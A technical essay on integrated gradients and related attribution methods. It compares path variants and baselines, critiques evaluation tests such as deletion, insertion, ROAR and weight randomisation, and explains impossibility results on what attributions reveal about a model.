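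Blur IG is a path method with a blurred baseline, although Xu and colleagues say that it "eliminates the need for a 'baseline' parameter". The user still has to set the maximum blur, and they advise making it large enough for the image to be "information-less", which is the 2017 paper's requirement for a baseline. The attributions sum to the score of the photograph minus the score of this blurred copy. A heavily blurred lemon is still yellow, so if the network relies partly on colour, some of the evidence is already present at the start of the path and gets no attribution. Xu and colleagues observe that Blur IG favours shape. On an image of a baboon, it emphasised the head and limbs, whereas IG with a greyscale copy as the baseline emphasised the pink face.

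### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues make the path depend on the model. Their method, Guided IG, starts at the baseline and computes the gradient. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it picks the 10 percent with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their values in the photograph. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process until every pixel matches the photograph. It moves pixels with large gradients later because their gradients may have shrunk by then.

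Guided IG satisfies sensitivity, completeness and dummy because no pixel reverses direction along the path. It satisfies implementation invariance because the path depends only on gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it preserves symmetry. They explain that this does not contradict the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry, because that claim is about using one path for every function, whereas Guided IG chooses a new path for each function.

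They do not claim linearity, and it fails in a small example with the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) and the functions F = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ and G = 4x₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example moves only the feature with the smallest gradient at each step.

| Function | Guided IG | IG |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| G | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| F + G | 2, 5 | 2.5, 4.5 |

For F, the gradient is smaller for x₂, so x₂ moves first and gets no credit because x₁ is still 0. Adding G makes the gradient larger for x₂, so x₁ now moves first and the credit for the product goes to x₂. The separate attributions add up to 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, but Guided IG gives 2 and 5 for the combined function, whereas IG's attributions add up correctly. The Guided IG explanation of two networks' average score may therefore differ from the average of their separate explanations.

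A path that adapts to the model can also magnify the effect of a small change in the baseline on the attributions. Take F = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0.01, 0), Guided IG moves x₁ first and attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. With the baseline (0, 0.01), it moves x₂ first and the attributions swap. IG attributes about 0.5 to each feature in both cases.

Kapishnikov and colleagues limit how far the path can move from the straight line by adding anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. Anchors would soften the reversal in this example. They also matter in practice, because a path that changes a few pixels at a time creates patchwork images that may be less realistic than faded ones. On retinal photographs, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619 for how well it picked out the areas that people had marked, compared with 0.833 for IG. With 20 anchors,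 it scored 0.863. On ImageNet, Guided IG scored higher without anchors (0.712) than with 20 (0.696), and IG scored 0.655 with the same network.

In another test, which doesn't use human markings, they computed attributions around a closed loop, from one image through two others and back. They argue that every pixel's total attribution should be zero, because the attributions around any loop cancel those around the same loop in reverse. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and a quarter of IG's on two networks, and a little over a quarter on a third network. But Guided IG is designed to favor small gradients, and smaller attributions reduce this error whether or not they are more accurate.

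The Guided IG paper concludes that the method performs well whatever the baseline. Its ImageNet results support this, but on the retinal photographs the score of the version with 20 anchors fell from 0.863 with a black baseline to 0.792 with two random baselines.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* returns to a path that does not depend on the model. It subtracts the baseline from the photograph and splits the difference into layers by singular value decomposition. Each layer is a pattern of columns multiplied by a pattern of rows, and its singular value measures its strength. The path adds the strongest layers first, so in photographs broad structure tends to appear before fine texture and noise.

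To avoid sudden jumps, each layer fades in over a fraction ω of the path. The strongest layer, with singular value σ₁, starts immediately, and layer i starts at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

With the recommended ω = 0.4, a layer one fifth as strong as the first starts growing at 0.48 and finishes at 0.88. If ω is 1, all layers grow together and the method is the same as IG.

A four-pixel image shows how the path behaves. Suppose the baseline is black (0), and the photograph has white pixels (1) everywhere except the bottom right, which is black:

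| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top, first layer only | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom, first layer only | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Top, complete image | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom, complete image | 1 | 0 |

After the first layer, one pixel is brighter than white, which is impossible in a real photograph. The black pixel has risen to 0.45 and must come back down, so it can receive credit even with a black baseline. The two top pixels go from 0 to 1 by different routes. If the model multiplies them and the second layer starts only when the first is complete, the left pixel gets 0.28 and the right one 0.72, although they are interchangeable.

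Spectral IG therefore violates the 2017 symmetry axiom. The paper proves instead that if flipping or rotating the image doesn't change the model's output, the attributions flip or rotate with the image. Spectral IG still satisfies completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. It also satisfies sensitivity, because when the image and baseline differ in a single pixel, the difference has only one layer and the path is straight.

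The method still requires a baseline, which the paper lists as a limitation. It also warns that the advantage depends on photographs having broad structure in their strong layers. In a test on text, ω = 0.4 gave worse results than IG in three of four settings.

### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek first plan a route through the model's predictions, then look for images to match. The route runs from the prediction for the photograph to equal probabilities for all labels. It follows the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability places the prediction on a sphere, where the shortest path is an arc to the target. With two labels and a nearly certain prediction, the halfway point is about 85 and 15 percent, compared with 75 and 25 on a straight line.

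FRInGe then adjusts the photograph in small steps so that the model's prediction for it approaches each point on the route, and adds up the gradients of the chosen label's score along the way. Dummy still holds, since a feature that doesn't affect the model's output has zero gradient. Linearity can fail because the path depends on the model. Symmetry can fail too, because the penalty that keeps the image smooth depends on where the pixels are. The path also depends on the scores for all the other labels, so two networks that always give "fireboat" the same score can get different attributions for it if their scores for "ferry" differ.

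The algorithm's stopping point serves as the baseline, but the network's prediction for that image can be far from even. For ResNet-50, even without the limit on step size, the final prediction was on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 88 labels, rather than all 1,000. With the limit on, ResNet-50's attributions missed the sum that completeness requires by an average of 42 percent, compared with 1 percent for ResNet-18. The 2017 paper recommended staying within 5 percent. FRInGe also took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

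### Three paths with three baselines

These complications might be worth accepting if a better path made the choice of baseline unimportant. The Spectral IG paper tested this on the network ResNet18, in the same 500-photograph experiment that produced IG's earlier scores for the all-zero, average-colour and blurred baselines. It compared the results using DiffID, a score that Yang, Akhtar and colleagues introduced in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*.

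DiffID compares two incomplete copies of a photograph. One keeps the pixels that the attributions rank highest, and the other keeps the same number of the lowest-ranked pixels. The network should give the first copy a higher score, and DiffID is the difference between the two scores, averaged over different numbers of pixels kept. Both copies look unnatural, so Yang and colleagues expect the subtraction to cancel much of the effect of using unnatural images, though they admit that some of it remains.

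| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.032 |

Spectral IG's score varies least across baselines, and the paper concludes that it is robust to the choice of baseline. But its lead over IG shrinks from 0.189 with the zero baseline to 0.010 with the blurred one, where IG also scores higher than Guided IG. Most of the new path's apparent advantage over the straight line comes from using the baseline with which IG scores lowest. Each method also scores highest with a different baseline, so the results don't identify a single best one.

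Attributions can also change with the baseline while the DiffID score stays the same. For the input (1, 0) in the earlier two-pixel model, F = x₁ × (1 − x₂), a black baseline gives all the credit to the bright pixel, and a white baseline gives it all to the dark one. If DiffID replaces missing pixels with mid-grey, keeping only the bright pixel gives a score of 0.5, and so does keeping only the dark one. DiffID is therefore zero with either baseline.

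Stability across the three baselines does not make any of them right. An edge detector that ignored the network would get the same score with all three, because it uses no baseline. Spectral IG also adds a setting, ω, that can affect the score more than the baseline does. On ImageNet with ResNet18, its DiffID is stable for ω between 0.3 and 0.5, but falls from 0.342 at 0.5 to 0.230 at 0.6, a drop more than three times as large as its variation across baselines.

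Other methods change both the path and the baseline, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *IG2* illustrates its curved path with max(x₁, x₂), where a straight line from the original baseline gives the smaller feature, x₂, no credit. The curved path gives x₂ some credit, but it starts from a new baseline, (0, 1). Since x₂ is the larger value there, even a straight line from the new baseline would give it credit, unless x₂ is also 1 at the input.

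This matters most for methods that use generative models to keep the path among realistic images, because they most directly address the worry about off-distribution inputs. In the Spectral IG paper's main comparison on ImageNet with ResNet18, two such methods got DiffID scores of 0.150 and 0.160, while IG got 0.159. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) examines newer versions, which build curved paths with models that generate images from noise. When it tested the baseline and the path separately, the curved paths did not consistently improve the attributions. A straight line from a baseline of Gaussian noise did as well or better without a generative model, and averaging the attributions from straight lines over many such baselines gave the best results overall.

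## Why tests of attributions need a baseline too

Researchers compare paths and baselines using DiffID scores, which they compute from photographs with some pixels replaced. The replacement value is another baseline they have to choose, and their choice can change which attribution method scores best, even when the model is just a weighted sum.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks an image's pixels by attribution. The tester replaces the highest-ranked few percent with a chosen value, such as black, runs the network again and records the score. The tester repeats this with the next few percent until no original pixels remain. If the attributions picked out pixels that the network relies on, the score falls early and the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts with an image made only of replacement values and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked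 first, so a large area is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the lack of any need for human annotations as an advantage of both tests, but warns that both curves depend on the replacement value.

The function F = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 7, shows how strong this dependence is. The table gives the output before the test, after one replacement and after both:

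| Replacement value | x₁ replaced first | x₂ replaced first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 4, 0 | x₁ first |
| 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 7, 6, 6 | x₂ first |

IG ranks x₁ first with baseline (0, 0), where the attributions are 4 and 3, and x₂ first with baseline (2, 2), where they are 0 and 1. Each ranking scores better than the other when the test replaces features with the value used in its own baseline.

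The same holds for every linear model. If r is the list of replacement values, replacing a feature lowers the output by exactly IG's attribution for that feature with baseline r. The curve falls fastest when the largest drops come first, so no ranking can beat the one from IG with baseline r. Someone who uses deletion to choose a baseline for a linear model will therefore choose r, the replacement values they used in the test.

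A test can match other kinds of method in a similar way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods for language models, including Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero. The paper notes that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in the prediction's probability. The paper instead measures how often the predicted label flips, which may weaken this advantage.

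Infidelity, another common measure, makes the choice of replacement explicit. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out, the tester specifies a probability distribution of changes I to the input and computes the average of

(φ · I − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions, φ · I is the change in output they predict, and the square bracket contains the actual change. For 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient (2, 1) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero for any distribution. IG's attributions of 4 and 3 have higher infidelity because they are amounts of output, and the formula uses them as rates per unit of input. For a nonlinear model, the attributions with the lowest infidelity depend on the changes the tester specifies.

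### Testing baselines against each other

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used deletion to compare baselines for the image network Inception V4. Sturmfels and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs with each baseline, then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. Uniform noise and the training data did better than most other baselines in both versions. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the pixels by the same amount.

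The linear example predicts this advantage for blur and may also explain part of the success of the other two. For a linear model, they are equivalent to the average image and mid-grey, which are both close to the average colour that one version of the test used as a replacement. But they also did well when the test blurred the pixels, so a match with the replacement cannot be the whole explanation. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would do even better if noise replaced the pixels, but left that experiment to others.

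They also tried replacing a box around the centre of mass of the attributions, because when a single pixel is replaced, its neighbours still reveal much of what it contained. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so even random attributions put the box in roughly the right place.

### Eleven replacements for the same pixels

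*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the replacement matters for a real network. It computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with different replacements, including plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could favour one method through the choice of replacement.

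They also prove that, for linear models, the best method depends on the replacement. If the replacement is 0, IG with a zero baseline and the gradient times the input both give the best possible ranking, as in the first row of the table above. For a test that instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they conclude that the plain gradient is best, but this result has the order backwards. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to x₁ raises the output of 2x₁ + x₂ by 1 on average, and adding it to x₂ raises the output by 1/2. A lower output means a better deletion score, so x₂ should come first, but the gradient ranks x₁ first. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best ranking does change with the replacement.

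Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. But 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so a method scores well if the first few pixels it inserts bring the image closer to what the network was trained on. A deletion test starts with a real photograph, and most of its score comes from images that are still fairly realistic. The stability of insertion is therefore weak evidence that its rankings are right, and those rankings were less stable on a second network, a vision transformer.

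Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make the result less dependent on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 replacements and 12 methods and found that the ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement. DiffID uses almost the same subtraction, so its scores probably depend on the replacement too.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a pixel while keeping the image realistic enough for the network to handle normally. They measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also made the images less realistic. ResNet-50 also confidently assigned labels to most of the images that consisted entirely of replacement values, which means that many of the replacements did not act as empty inputs.

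Filling the gaps with a generative model makes the images look more natural, but it can also hide the effect of removing an important feature. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An attribution method that correctly ranks the snow highest gets no credit, because the generative model fills the gap with more snow. If another method ranks the dog highest, the generative model may replace the dog with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky".

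Picard and colleagues propose a learned replacement instead. They search for an image that makes every unit in the network's second-to-last layer output zero, so the last layer's output depends only on its biases. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases. Each network has one such image for all photographs, and the images for nine networks were very different. The learned image removed more information for a given loss of realism than the standard replacements did.

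This success partly follows from how they measure it. They measure removal by the fall in raw scores, and zero activations reduce those scores to constants. They measure realism by the distance to the nearest training image, and they point out that zero activations limit this distance too. They do not show that tests with the learned image rank attribution methods correctly. The linear example suggests that IG would have an advantage in such tests if it used the same image as its baseline.

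Researchers still use deletion and insertion, but more cautiously. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat the scores as dependent on the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that it matters whether the test tracks the network's confidence in its predicted label or in the correct one.

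### Retraining after removal

Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that the score in a deletion test may fall only because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out by retraining. In their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), they rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution and replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the replaced pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should drop sharply.

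Their control experiment is good evidence for retraining. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network. They also checked the test on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Accuracy dropped early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

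IG did badly on this test. On all three image collections, removing the pixels that IG ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random did, and IG did no better than an edge filter that ignores the network. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline and 25 steps for IG. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from many noisy copies of each image, did far better than random removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG scored poorly on ROAR despite satisfying its axioms, and took this as a sign that the field needs benchmarks.

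Later work gives several reasons to doubt this verdict on IG. The first is that a retrained network can rely on different features from the original. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate method gives all the credit to the first feature, but a network retrained without it can get the same information from the second, so accuracy barely drops and the method looks bad.

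The pattern of replaced pixels can also reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method removes the object, and the new network can tell the side from the grey hole left behind. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained networks on only the black-and-white masks marking the pixels an attribution method would remove. With masks from one variant of IG, accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for the full photographs. This could help explain why IG did worse than chance on ROAR, because a random mask carries no information about the label.

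To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Each adjacent neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. They then compared two versions of the test, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour as the replacement, the rankings of eight methods under the two versions had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61, so a good replacement value was still needed even with retraining. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, so their test, ROAD, leaves retraining out and runs in about 1 percent of the time.

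Both tests also give blurry attributions better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, passed finished attribution maps through two simple filters that spread each value over its neighbours. The filters have no access to the network, so they cannot add information about it. Yet the two filters improved the score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR, and in 76 and 78 under ROAD.

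This seems to be because removing a solid patch from a photograph destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network was still right 71 percent of the time. When they removed a rectangle of the same total size, accuracy was 28 percent, although they placed the rectangle at random, without regard to what any network relies on. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' lead may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

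### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the images. If an explanation stays the same when random numbers replace the trained weights, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that explanations from random networks were very similar to those from trained ones, both visually and by numerical measures. When they randomised the layers of a handwritten-digit network one after another, starting with the output, the rank correlation between the sizes of the IG attributions before and after stayed close to 1.

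In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to two choices in the analysis, one of which was the black baseline. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and IG gives them zero attribution for any network, trained or random. Two lists that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever the other numbers are. When they compared only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random.

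Most of that 0.4 also comes from the baseline. IG multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, which is the same for both networks, so bright pixels tend to get large attributions from either. Multiplying a digit image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two results whose sizes have a correlation of 0.424.

The other choice was to ignore signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that this experiment had not shown IG to be untrustworthy, and said explicitly that they were not showing it to be trustworthy.

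In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested IG attributions with and without their signs. When they randomised the layers of an ImageNet network from the top down, the signed attributions' correlation with the originals fell to zero almost immediately. But in pictures showing only the size of each attribution, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The signs of the IG attributions changed, but the shape of the digit was still visible, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a picture for a legitimate explanation.

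Both sides are right about IG, because its attributions depend on the weights but the usual pictures of them can hide this. The pictures matter a great deal in practice because most people look at them instead of reading the 150,528 individual values.

Passing the test is also only weak evidence that an attribution is right, because an attribution can change with the weights and still be wrong. An accurate attribution can also fail the test. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over digit images and made the brightness of the noise encode the label. A network trained on these images was over 99 percent accurate, but its attributions from expected gradients looked like those of a random network. Those scattered attributions accurately showed what the trained network used.

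### Tests with a known answer

When researchers build the data themselves, they can know in advance what a network should rely on. Sturmfels and colleagues used this to show that judging attributions by eye can mislead. They set the top-left corner of each digit image to a brightness that encoded the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network classified these images with over 99 percent accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector with some smoothing, which does not use the network at all, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation.

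Boxes that people draw around objects have the same weakness, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which still uses them, calls them only a proxy.

IG with a black baseline would also fail the corner-patch test on the digit 0. The patch for 0 is black, so it would get zero attribution. A tester who knows that the network relies on the corner would count this as an error, even though the all-black baseline already contains the code for 0.

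Recent benchmarks plant features in more elaborate ways. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the label, so any attribution to it is an error. The benchmark counts the whole shape as the correct answer. But a network might tell a square from a circle by one corner, and the benchmark would then penalize an accurate attribution to that corner alone. FunnyBirds, which *ConEx* (2026) uses alongside insertion and deletion, measures the importance of a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail by making controlled changes to them. This avoids replacing removed parts with grey pixels, but it works only for images that someone can edit part by part.

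We know that a planted feature matters, but not how much credit it should get. In F = x₁ × x₂, for example, both features matter, but their shares of the credit depend on the baseline. A benchmark that scores the amounts has to define the correct amounts, and that definition depends on a baseline too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines true importance as the change in output after an intervention on the input, which requires choosing what to change the input to.

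One test in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a linear rule with 5 informative features out of 20. It defines the correct attribution of a feature as the size of its weight times its distance from the training average, as a share of the total. The attribution methods being tested also use the training average as their baseline. IG would get a perfect score if applied to the true rule, because the benchmark's answer is IG's formula without the sign. For nonlinear rules, the benchmark's answer is each input multiplied by the gradient of the true function, which is also an attribution method.

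The correct attribution can also depend on what someone means by a cause. *Causal Integrated Gradients* scores methods on simulated data in which some features influence others, and it treats each feature's causal effect as the correct attribution. In its small example, x₁ influences x₂, and the correct attribution for x₂ is zero because x₂ has no independent effect. A user who wants to know which inputs the model uses would need to score methods against a different standard.

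### Were axioms necessary?

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they knew of no test that could isolate a method's own errors. Later researchers found such tests. One randomises the network's weights and leaves the images unchanged. Guided backpropagation, which the sensitivity axiom had already ruled out, produced the same pictures after randomisation on every network that Adebayo and colleagues tried, which can only be a fault of the method. In the corner patch test, the experimenters know that the network relies on the patch, so a method that highlights the digit is wrong.

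These tests detect methods that largely ignore the network. For finer comparisons, the 2017 complaint has held up well. ROAR was meant to remove the side effects of altering images, but its results depend on the shape of the removed region and the colour used to fill it. No test described here can show which of two reasonable baselines is correct, because each test either uses its own baseline or checks only that important features get some credit.

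Axioms do not settle which baseline to use either, since a method can satisfy them with any baseline. They are more useful for finding faults in how a method divides credit among features. For example, DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two equivalent networks, which a deletion test on one network would not reveal. A deletion test becomes informative once someone has chosen a comparison for other reasons. If a bank wants to know how an applicant differs from the average one, replacing features with their averages is the right test, and a method that does badly on it is measuring something else.

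## What attributions cannot tell a user

People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a slightly different input. A refused applicant who sees a large attribution for debt may conclude that paying some of it off would lower their risk score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses when the attributions come from IG, SHAP or any other method that is complete and linear. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

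### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test between two hypotheses about the model near the input. One might be that the output rises when debt rises slightly from its present value, and the other that it falls. The user chooses between them by applying a rule to the attributions, such as answering "rises" whenever debt has a positive attribution. The theorem covers every possible rule, including those that involve chance.

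Sensitivity and specificity measure how good a rule is. Sensitivity (the statistical term, not the axiom) is the probability of answering "rises" when the output rises. Specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. Many models fit each hypothesis, so each probability is for the model on which the rule does worst.

A user who ignored the attributions and answered "rises" with probability 0.7 would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two would add up to 1 for any other probability as well. By the theorem, they add up to at most 1 for every rule based on the attributions, so in the worst case the attributions don't help the user at all.

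### The four premises

Two of the proof's premises, completeness and linearity, concern the attribution method. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline distribution, which may be a single baseline. Linearity matters for additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each. For the proof, each feature in such a model must get the attribution that its own function would get alone, which by completeness is that function's value at the input minus its average value over the baselines.

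Completeness and the linearity axiom from 2017 do not together rule out a method that reveals a feature's local effect. In a model with two features, a rule could give x₁ its partial derivative at the input and give x₂ the rest of the difference in output. That rule satisfies both axioms and reveals the local effect of x₁ exactly. The dummy axiom excludes it, because x₂ can get credit even when the model depends only on x₁. IG, expected gradients and Baseline Shapley all satisfy dummy too, so the theorem covers them.

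The third premise is that the baseline distribution has some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image easily meets this condition when the user asks about small changes to a bright pixel. The fourth premise is that the class of possible models includes models that behave the same near the input but differently far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models fail it because their slopes are the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives its slope.

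### Giving a model any attribution

To illustrate the construction with one feature, suppose the model is f(z) = z, the input is 5, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 4 and 6. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(5) − f(0), so the single feature's attribution must be 5.

Now add the term k × ReLU(4 − z) to the model. This term is zero whenever z is at least 4, so the model behaves exactly as before between 4 and 6. At the baseline the term equals 4k, which changes the attribution to 5 − 4k. One can therefore produce any attribution by choosing k, and a network needs only one extra ReLU to do it. The same trick works for the model 10 − z, which falls between 4 and 6:

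| Model | Behaviour from 4 to 6 | Output at the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | Rises from 4 to 6 | 0 | 5 |
| z + 2 × ReLU(4 − z) | Rises from 4 to 6 | 8 | −3 |
| 10 − z − 2.5 × ReLU(4 − z) | Falls from 6 to 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 − z − 0.5 × ReLU(4 − z) | Falls from 6 to 4 | 8 | −3 |

A user who sees an attribution of 5 cannot tell the first model from the third. If they answer "rises" with probability r when the attribution is 5, they are right about the first model with probability r and about the third with probability 1 − r. Their sensitivity is therefore at most r and their specificity at most 1 − r, which is the bound in the theorem. Knowing the model's output does not help, since all four models return 5 at the input.

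With many features, one adds a separate term for each. Because of linearity, each term changes only its own feature's attribution, so one can set every attribution to any value.

The terms may have to be very large if most of the baseline distribution lies close to the input. If only 1 percent of it lies outside the neighbourhood, a term must be 100 times as large there to have the same effect on the attribution. Raw scores can be that large, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. For a model that outputs probabilities, this construction can therefore change the attributions much less when the baseline distribution is concentrated near the input.

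### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where someone wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. The other is finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. For spurious features, the two hypotheses are that small changes to the feature don't change the output and that they do.

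Bilodeau and colleagues also tested both uses on trained networks, since a worst-case theorem does not predict how ordinary networks behave. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing.

These results matter more in practice than the theorem, because nobody built the networks to mislead. The tabular results suggest that using a baseline far from the input is a large part of the problem, since methods that stay near the input avoided some of it, but the image results show that staying near the input is not always enough.

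### Errors in simple models

An attribution can have the wrong sign even in a very simple model. This weakens one reply to the theorem, which is that it concerns only worst cases and that a rule could fail on a few contrived models yet still be right about nearly every model people train.

A quadratic can easily produce errors of this kind. For F(z) = cz − z², with baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is c − 1 and the slope at the input is c − 2, so their signs differ whenever c is between 1 and 2. If c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, the attribution has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. In those cases the output rises from the baseline to a peak and has begun to fall by the time it reaches the input. A realistic example is the benefit of a drug, which may well rise with the dose and then fall.

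*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives small models in which SHAP assigns a score of zero to the only feature relevant to the prediction. A model with two yes-or-no features can do this:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. If the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely as baselines, the average output is 1.5, so the attributions must sum to −0.5. Setting x₁ to 1 first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, while setting it second raises the average from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value gives x₁ zero and x₂ the whole −0.5. Yet when x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. A user looking for features that affect this prediction would pick x₂ instead of x₁.

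### What the user has to know about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if, given what the user already knows about the type of model, it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone did not. By this standard, the gradient at a single point is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that may have any depth. Both remain uninformative even if the user collects any finite number of explanations.

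Their results make it harder to blame every failure on the baseline, because a gradient has no baseline. The function f(z) = z − 0.01 × sin(1000z) shows how a gradient can mislead. It never differs from z by more than 0.01, so over any sizeable distance it rises at a rate of about 1. But its slope at 0 is 1 − 10 = −9, so a user who relied on the gradient would expect a steep fall. Günther and colleagues deal only with tabular data, but ripples like this may partly explain why even local methods did badly on images.

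Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative when their rate of change is limited, and that SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the trees is limited, but the user has to know the limit. They therefore recommend giving people information about a model's complexity or stability together with the explanation.

Integrated gradients (IG) can tell a user about the slope at the input if there is a limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose a model has one feature, the input lies a distance D above the baseline, and the slope changes by at most β per unit. The attribution divided by D is the average slope between the two points. The slope at the input can differ from this average by at most βD/2, so halving the distance to the baseline halves the uncertainty. For example, an attribution of 2 over a distance of 2 means an average slope of 1. If β is 0.5, the slope at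 the input is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is rising there. If β is 2, the slope could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and a user can't tell from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling.

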